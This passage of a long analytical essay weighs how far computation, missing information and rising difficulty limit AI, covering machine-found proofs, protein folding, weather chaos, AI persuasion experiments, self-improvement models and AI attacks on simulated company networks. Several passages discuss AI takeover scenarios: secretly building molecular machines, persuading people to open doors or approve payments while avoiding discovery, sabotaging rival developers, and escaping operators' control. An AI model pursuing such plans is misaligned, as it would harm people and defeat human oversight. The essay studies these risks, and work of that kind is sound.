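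In Sunehag's terms, this was a success through grind, but the effort was tiny compared with exhaustive search. The 130 billion tokens amount to about 2³⁷, so a brute-force search with one step per token could settle only 37 yes-or-no choices, far too few to find the 166-page proof. The agents must have ruled out nearly all possible arguments without trying them, as a Go program ignores most legal moves.

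They also started from a lot of human work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the general approach, known as forcing, to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the problems. Even an unreliable rumour of that kind is useful, because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

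The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on closely related problems. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If the agents did benefit from such a hint, the problem required more work than was done in the 88 hours.

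### Whether the proof is right

The proof is probably correct, though its official status is still open. NPR reported in September that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians had broadly accepted the result. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) gave a more cautious account in October, reporting that several research groups were still working through the paper and code.

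Part of the difficulty is that the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares them and finds steps that don't match. One estimate in the paper needs information about four more derivatives of a function than the result describes, while the closest estimate in the code needs five. In another place, both the estimate and the reasoning behind it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not say that the paper is wrong, but they warn that the code doesn't confirm the argument people read in the paper.

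In a small experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the code compiled might think the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general even harder than deciding whether programs stop. Particular cases can still be easy. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in one passage of the Navier–Stokes proof, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in 3 minutes and 24 seconds.

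The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December still referred to "claims" and defended an unhurried evaluation. Port's commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, says the rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal followed by a two-year wait. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

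On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

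Mathematicians have so far learned little from OpenAI's proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Sunehag cites two papers that have made some progress. One, posted the day after the announcement, used a language model to study the Lean code and prove a further result. The other explains part of the construction more accessibly. Slow human understanding is a serious loss for mathematics, but it wouldn't stop a machine from using a result it had found.

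### The missing failures

All these successes come from problems that someone chose. Engineers translate a problem into SAT when they expect a solver to be able to solve it. Programmers worked on chess and Go for decades partly because the rules are exact and every game has a clear result. A company that runs 10,000 agents on a famous problem is more likely to publish a proof than to report that the agents failed. We therefore can't infer from a list of solved problems what share of important problems machines can solve.

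OpenAI's experiment doesn't provide that share either. The company tried all the Millennium problems that were still open, including P versus NP, and announced an answer only to Navier–Stokes. But it moved agents away from the other problems once the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising, so they never got a comparable effort.

On the same day as the stronger Navier–Stokes claim, Alpöge announced a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking software and its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof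 within a day or so. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A machine may be able to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for 167 years, so a problem's age and reputation are not good measures of how much computation it needs.

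Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a program can check a proposed proof quickly, so agents can make thousands of failed attempts and lose only computing time. Programs can also quickly check SAT solutions and finished games of Go. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, where there is no program to check the plan and no second attempt.

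## Predicting molecules, weather and people

Some of the best-known accounts of an AI catastrophe rely on a plan that has to work the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, describes a plan in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. They assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds machines that kill everyone at once. The AI would have to predict how entirely new molecules behave and what the people handling them will do. In other accounts, an AI steers markets or elections by predicting how millions of people will react.

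Limited computation and missing information both restrict this kind of foresight, but a system that can test and correct its plans needs much less of it.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could take an enormous number of shapes. If each of 100 amino acids has three possible positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Trying ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second.

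In the 1990s, theorists proved that predicting a protein's folded shape is NP-hard in several simplified models. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, a Harvard report, proved this for two typical ways of writing down a large molecule's energy. In 1998 two groups proved it for an even simpler model, which lays the chain out on a grid and treats each amino acid as either attracted to water or repelled by it. The best fold in this model puts the most pairs of water-repelling amino acids next to each other.

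Protein folding then became a standard example for people who doubted that a superintelligence could design molecular machines. Ramez Naam used it in his version of the hardness argument. The Harvard report, however, noted that an algorithm could still be efficient if it exploited properties of proteins that rule out the artificial shapes in the proofs.

Yudkowsky argued early on that natural proteins do have such properties. According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, he reasoned that proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found useful ones, so the problem must have a structure that a machine can learn.

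A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short scrambled string, and changing one character of the file changes the whole string unpredictably. If protein folding worked like that, changing one amino acid would give an unrelated shape, and evolution could not improve a protein in small steps. Yudkowsky added that a designer can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict and doesn't have to handle every natural protein.

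In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely proved him right about natural proteins. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 at CASP14, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score reflects how many amino acids are close to their correct positions, and scientists regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. The network had learned from more than 100,000 known structures. It compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are probably touching.

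AlphaFold 2's success doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern every possible chain. According to the critique, natural proteins have only a few thousand basic folds and are "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean", so any program specialised for them is guaranteed to fail on other chains. This conclusion is too strong, because if P differs from NP, an efficient program must fail on some chains, but not necessarily on every chain unlike its training data. AlphaFold often correctly predicts the shapes of proteins designed from scratch, and designers use it to weed out bad candidates. Still, its success with natural proteins is weak evidence about machinery unlike anything in nature.

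Knowing a protein's shape also leaves a lot unknown. A passage in *protein quotes*, a collection on a Brown University website, divides folding into three problems: how the forces between atoms determine the shape, how to predict the shape from the sequence, and how the chain folds so quickly. AlphaFold 2 addressed the second, but it gave little information about how proteins move and was unreliable for regions with no fixed shape. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, added predictions of how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. The designer of a molecular machine would also need to know which reactions it carries out, and how fast.

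### The price of accuracy in chemistry

Chemical reactions depend on electrons, which obey the Schrödinger equation. Solving it exactly is hard because every electron affects every other. On a grid with K points in each direction, describing N electrons takes K^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

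Chemists therefore use approximations. The table gives the growth rates of the standard versions.

| Method | Growth in running time | Ten times as many electrons or atoms takes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical force field, which treats atoms as balls on springs | about N log N per time step | slightly more than 10 times as long |
| Density functional theory, which replaces separate electrons with their overall density | N³ | 1,000 times as long |
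| GW, which describes more accurately how electrons respond to each other | N⁴ | 10,000 times as long |
| Coupled cluster, a common standard of accuracy for small molecules | N⁷ | 10 million times as long |
| Exact solution on a grid | exponential | an exponent ten times as large |

Even the polynomial methods can take too long to be practical. Suppose density functional theory takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, density functional theory would take about two years and GW about 19,000 years. The running time of newer variants grows more slowly because they ignore weak effects between distant electrons, which can make them less accurate.

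The approximations lose accuracy when they are used to predict a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through it. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for example. The simplest form of density functional theory can underestimate it by half. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested a refined form of the GW method, which was much more accurate but still wrong by roughly 7–11% for calcium oxide, diamond and zinc oxide. None of these methods can guarantee an answer within 1% for every material.

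Machine learning helps more with speed than with accuracy. A neural network trained on density functional calculations can simulate far more atoms than the original method, but it reproduces that method's errors. Training on laboratory measurements or more accurate calculations can reduce the errors, if enough of that data exists. A large quantum computer could represent the electrons' joint state directly, but finding the lowest-energy state is probably still hard in the worst case.

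An approximation can still be very useful if someone tests the results. Researchers can use a rough calculation to rule out most of several thousand candidate materials and a better one to narrow down the rest, then make and test the few that remain. AI protein design works similarly. In laboratory tests reported in 2023, 19% of the designs from RFdiffusion, a program that generates new proteins, stuck to their chosen targets. BindCraft, published in 2025, averaged about 46%.

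These rates are remarkable for molecules that never existed before, but they show why a plan without any testing is so hard to carry out. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts and each design works with probability 46%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work the first time is less than one in 2,000. At the same success rate, testing eight versions of each part, 80 tests in all, raises the chance of getting a working version of every part to about 93%. Both figures are optimistic, because real failures tend to cluster on difficult parts and a working machine requires much more than parts that stick to their targets.

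Better prediction reduces the number of tests an AI needs, perhaps eventually to very few. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI needs almost none, which makes the story much harder to believe than a slower plan with a laboratory. But a laboratory makes it harder for an AI to work in secret, because experiments take time, equipment and people, and a supplier or a cleaner may notice that something is wrong. A randomised trial has examined the separate question of how much AI helps people with the practical work. An attacker who uses an existing molecule avoids most of the design problem.

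### Forecasting the weather

Forecasting the weather far ahead would require extraordinarily good measurements, even with unlimited computing power. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a number he had rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506, and the simulated weather soon became completely different from the first run. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic.

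Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays useful:

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ / (C · ε)),

where ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Making the measurements a million times more accurate then adds ln(1,000,000)/0.35, or about 40 days, because a million is roughly 20 doublings. Another 40 days would require another million-fold improvement.

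Ganguly also argues that no algorithm can determine its own forecasting limit for every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch, and even a complete one would not rule out good estimates in particular cases. Weather forecasters, for example, estimate their limits by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

In 1969 Lorenz proposed a stronger limit on weather prediction. If he was right, the limit is shorter than forty days. The formula assumes that all errors grow at the same rate, but errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a gust soon becomes a mistake about a thundercloud, and later about a storm system hundreds of kilometres wide. Better instruments remove the larger errors but leave the smaller ones, which grow fastest.

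Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km wide to features 1,000 km wide. In the type of turbulence Lorenz considered, each such doubling takes about 63% as long when the features are half as wide. An error that starts at 250 km therefore needs about 3.1 days to reach 500 km, one that starts at 125 km needs two days to reach 250 km, and so on. There are infinitely many of these steps, but together they take only about 13.5 days. If forecasters already measured everything down to 1 km, measuring everything smaller perfectly would extend the forecast by about three hours. Under the simple formula, by contrast, better measurements can extend the forecast without limit.

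The usual estimate of this limit is about two weeks, but it isn't certain that the real atmosphere behaves this way at every scale. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to find adjusted starting conditions that kept its forecasts useful for more than 30 days. They needed to know the later weather to find those conditions, so they couldn't have made these forecasts in advance. The result suggests that some of the error in current forecasts comes from poor starting data, unless the adjustments were partly making up for mistakes in the model.

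### Control instead of prediction

According to a saying attributed to John von Neumann, people will control unstable processes, and this may not require a long forecast. For example, when a broom is balanced upright on a hand, a small tilt doubles about every fifth of a second if nobody corrects it. A forecast of the unattended broom's position ten seconds ahead would span 50 doublings, which multiply the initial error by about 10¹⁵. But a person can keep the broom upright just by seeing which way it is leaning and moving their hand several times a second.

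Chaotic systems can be easier to control because they are sensitive to small changes. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system close to a chosen pattern. Each nudge requires only a short forecast, and errors in that forecast can be corrected after the next measurement.

The controller still needs frequent measurements, a quick response and enough force in the right place. Von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the weather, but they haven't. It is usually easier to control the things the weather affects. The owner of a data centre can install a backup generator without knowing when the next storm will come. An AI with a long-term goal could take similar precautions, but controlling a society is harder than balancing a broom because another agent might remove the generator.

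### Open-ended environments

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no agent can choose its actions in the real world by optimising. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, so a game of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Outside games and texts, the number of things that could happen next is unlimited.

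Heylighen concludes that any intelligent agent must ignore nearly all possibilities from the start. Animals do this with many separate evolved preferences, such as a dislike of bitter food, and language models do it with what they have learned from human writing. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would have no such filters. If it tried to remove every obstacle, it would have to consider termites, hurricanes, software bugs and every human being. Its solutions would also interact. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust. Heylighen therefore thinks it "astronomically unlikely" that a single-minded AI could become powerful enough to exterminate humanity.

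The argument works against an agent that compares every possible plan. But Heylighen's own examples show that competence doesn't require this, since chess programs win without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences and language models answer questions without examining 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts. A filter can also serve a single goal. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which moves deserve attention by playing against itself, with winning as its only aim. A filter for the world would be much harder to learn, because the world isn't a closed game like chess. An agent also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles. Companies, for example, call an exterminator when termites appear instead of planning for every termite in advance.

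Heylighen is more convincing on missing information. He expects more reasoning to bring diminishing returns in predicting societies, markets and the weather, because there isn't enough reliable data to reason from. Crime statistics may show where burglaries are likely, but no system can work out from them who will commit which crime, or when. Similarly, if someone picks a PIN by rolling dice, no analysis of their emails will reveal it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everyone's behaviour, but an AI with a modest advantage over the people it competes with could still be dangerous. Heylighen himself warns about AI agents that copy themselves and evolve.

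The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has a different reason to expect limits. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result, so finding the result takes about as much work as running the process. His best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of cells, as does Sunehag's rule, the one with the power-of-two shortcut. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left-hand neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right-hand neighbour is 1. The central column of the resulting pattern looks random, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that computing the column's nth value takes at least on the order of n steps.

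Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated AI risk for about four hours in November 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, lists a section on irreducibility as a limit on intelligence within the first ten minutes. According to the episode description, Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) praised their efforts to understand each other, while a commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* complained that Wolfram gave Yudkowsky no substantive opposition.

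Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but sometimes simulating every step is fast enough. Following Rule 30's central column for a million steps takes about a trillion updates, which a computer performing a billion a second completes in 17 minutes. Simulating a society is much harder, because the simulation would need an accurate description of everyone in it and would have to run faster than the society does. A planner who can't do this has to rely on patterns that are easier to predict, such as rush-hour traffic, or act in small steps and watch what happens.

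### Persuasion one reply at a time

Conversation allows this kind of step-by-step correction, because each reply shows the persuader how the last message was received. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations in total.

In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told which they were chatting with. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversations did, and all the human groups moved them less than the AI systems did.

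| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | none | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | two more four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

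The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

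In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Friends, or people speaking face to face, might do better against an AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, which may have held the human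 experts back.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that an AI can change someone's mind for a short time without a long-range forecast, but only weak evidence that it could steer a country. A lasting change might require repeated conversations, whose effects the experiments didn't measure, and rivals could use the same technology. But some harmful plans only need someone to make one decision, such as opening a door or approving a payment, so the effect doesn't have to last.

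Such a plan may not require predicting who will agree. If one person in 100 would help, and their decisions are independent, approaching 300 people gives a 95% chance of finding at least one who will. But if one in 100 would report the approach, the chance that somebody does is also 95%. Better predictions would let an AI approach fewer people, which would reduce the risk of discovery.

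## Models of self-improvement when each step gets harder

The limits on prediction and persuasion apply to an AI of a given ability, but an AI that can design a better successor might not stay at that ability for long. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether he was right depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement speeds up the search for the next one but may also make the next one harder to find.

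### Naam's argument

The novelist Ramez Naam argued in two 2014 guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog that the growing difficulty would outpace the gains from self-improvement. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* used chemistry as its model. According to Naam, even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules take time proportional to N², so he supposed that designing a mind of level N might take N² units of work. Hertling admired the posts, but his *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

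In the original version, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. In this model, the AI can do twice as much work as the team, which is enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 70% of its own level of 2. But the less able team had just built a mind of level 2, so the AI should be able to do at least as well. Gwern adds that the AI could make an equally intelligent successor by copying its own files.

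An updated version of Naam's post corrects the figure. If a team of ability 1 builds a mind of level 2, that mind can do twice as much work as the team in the same time. Twice the work raises the achievable level by a factor of √2, so the successor has level 2.83, a gain of 41%. The next has level 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and no later mind exceeds level 4, twice the level of the first AI.

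This ceiling depends both on quadratic difficulty and on the model's assumptions that every generation has the same time and hardware and starts its design from scratch. Gwern's point about getting more computing power applies here, because the ceiling would be 8 instead of 4 if every generation had twice as many computers, and 400 if it had a hundred times as many.

### A model in which work accumulates

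Suppose instead that each improvement builds on earlier work. Let I be the system's level, measured by how much research effort it supplies per year, and let reaching level I take a total effort of I^k, counted from the beginning. A larger k means that improvement gets harder more quickly. Total effort then grows at the rate I:

d(I^k)/dt = I, and therefore dI/dt = I^(2−k) / k.

The table starts at level 1 and assumes that a level-1 system would need one year to repeat all the work that led to it. In the last row, total effort doubles with each additional level.

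| Total effort to reach level I | Growth over time | Years to level 2 | Years to level 10 | Years to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √I (k = ½) | infinite after one year | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| I (k = 1) | exponential | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| I² (k = 2) | linear | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| I³ (k = 3) | like the square root of time | 4.5 | 149 | 15,000 |
| 2^(I−1) | roughly logarithmic | 0.7 | 62 | 6 × 10²⁷ |

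All of these systems eventually pass every level, even when difficulty grows exponentially, though in that case it may take longer than the universe has existed. A ceiling has to come from something the equation leaves out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several candidates, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a lack of training data in some fields.

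The infinite growth for k below 1 is also unrealistic, because building and testing a successor takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses a model by Ray Solomonoff in which computers do the research that doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the system reaches that minimum in just under four years and then grows exponentially, doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year.

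We can't derive k from complexity classes. They describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, whereas k describes how much research it takes to find a better design. Finding an optimal circuit layout is NP-hard, but we can't predict from that how many years of research the next improvement in approximate layouts will take. We therefore have to estimate k from the history of research.

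### Whether ideas get harder to find

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen and research productivity had fallen across a range of industries. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This doesn't show that k is above 1. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. If the chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their density, k would have been around 0.2, and the equation would predict explosive growth.

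Naam uses Intel as a real example of self-improvement without an explosion. The company designed better processors using software that ran on its existing ones, yet the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. But the processors didn't do most of the research, and faster ones didn't make Intel's engineers think any faster. The example is therefore good evidence about a loop in which people still do much of the work, but weaker evidence about one in which machines do nearly all of it.

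In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad gave further reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating. Slow steps such as experiments can delay the rest of the work, and physical resources are limited. He also argued that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it, as in chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only a steady rise in ratings. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained growth towards infinity "a strong assumption".

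The chess example is hard to interpret, however. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a chess rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. Returns to computing power therefore look worse if we measure ability by rating than if we measure it by odds. The growth equation avoids this problem by defining ability as research effort, but that is much harder to measure than a chess rating.

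Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is that each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and that this continues from one system to the next. If we count each doubling of ability as comparable and keep computing power fixed, the growth equation meets this criterion only when k is below 1. Progress can speed up without meeting the criterion. For example, if a company doubles its number of computers while each advance takes 50% more computation, the advances come faster.

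### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their estimate has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has roughly tripled each year as well, so efficiency has risen in proportion to effort.
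- Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, so that the next tripling takes no longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. (With compounding, the figure is closer to 17%.) They estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

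Their figures give a k of about 1.8, which means growth slower than exponential but faster than linear. Other estimates they cite would give quite different values. In one recent estimate, efficiency increases tenfold each year. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The table shows the k for each combination, if everything else stays the same.

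| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Staff four times as productive | Staff twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold | 0.8 | 1.7 |

One of the four combinations is already explosive, but it is probably the least likely, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may have contributed more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%, enough to cross the threshold.

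The AI companies' own measurements all suggest a stronger loop, but they are self-reported and none measures k directly. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code isn't necessarily more progress. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. The model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant, because poor judgement about which experiments to run could hold up an otherwise automated laboratory.

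OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds the models useful, but it measures only the input to research. If research effort has grown much faster than before and algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, research is giving lower returns than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and k is higher.

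### Temporary and shared acceleration

An explosive phase could also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computation, and AI cuts the computation needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, and they think the acceleration might not extend beyond those fields.

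In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold, using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is above 1 when a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, so that gains build on each other. It falls below 1 when the remaining improvements become hard enough to find. The acceleration then ends, although progress may continue.

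Burtsev also shows that one company's figures may not be enough to determine whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on 0.4 of its gains to the other through publications, staff or shared tools. Neither could keep accelerating alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company can also progress quickly by buying more computers while its reproduction number stays below 1, so fast progress is not a reliable sign that the threshold has been crossed.

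### Danger without a runaway

Naam's argument is about whether growth would keep accelerating, and catastrophe doesn't obviously require that. Gwern compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway train, which is dangerous once it escapes its operators' control, even if it never gets near the speed of light. Similarly, a system that stopped improving well above human ability could still be dangerous.

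More computing power can make up for a high k. In the growth equation, a system with k = 2 takes 18 years to get from level 1 to level 10. If a hundred copies worked together with no loss of efficiency, it would take 66 days, though growth would still be linear throughout, with no explosion in the mathematical sense. Real research teams lose some of this gain because their members duplicate work and have to coordinate, and experiments may take just as long however many copies there are.

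Speed has a similar effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case where AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of AI progress would then happen every year, and governments, safety researchers and AI companies would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

Whether a lead over competitors lasts depends more on k. Suppose two developers follow the same curve a year apart. With k = 1, the leader's system is always about 2.7 times as capable as its rival's. With k = 2, it is always half a level ahead, which is a large advantage at level 1 but only 5% at level 10. Steeply rising difficulty therefore helps followers catch up in relative terms, unless the leader uses its early advantage to stop them, for example by buying up the available chips or sabotaging their work.

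Naam's best remaining point is that the first AI smarter than a human will probably be far less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who produced it and its hardware. This is reassuring if the AI is a single mind working at human speed, but less so if its developer can run hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as training ends.

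## What dangerous tasks have taken in practice

An attacker needs only one weakness in one system to break into a computer network. They don't need a program that can determine, for every piece of software, whether it has an exploitable flaw, and no such program can exist. Suppose a network has 20 computers and each has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 64%. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can also give up on a well-protected network and try another. Theorems about the hardest cases are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a break-in needs. Tests and real attacks are more direct evidence, and the cost in money is now known for some of them.

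### Attacks on imitation companies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and measures how far AI systems get in attacking them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. The AI starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

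Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later raised that figure to 3, and reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

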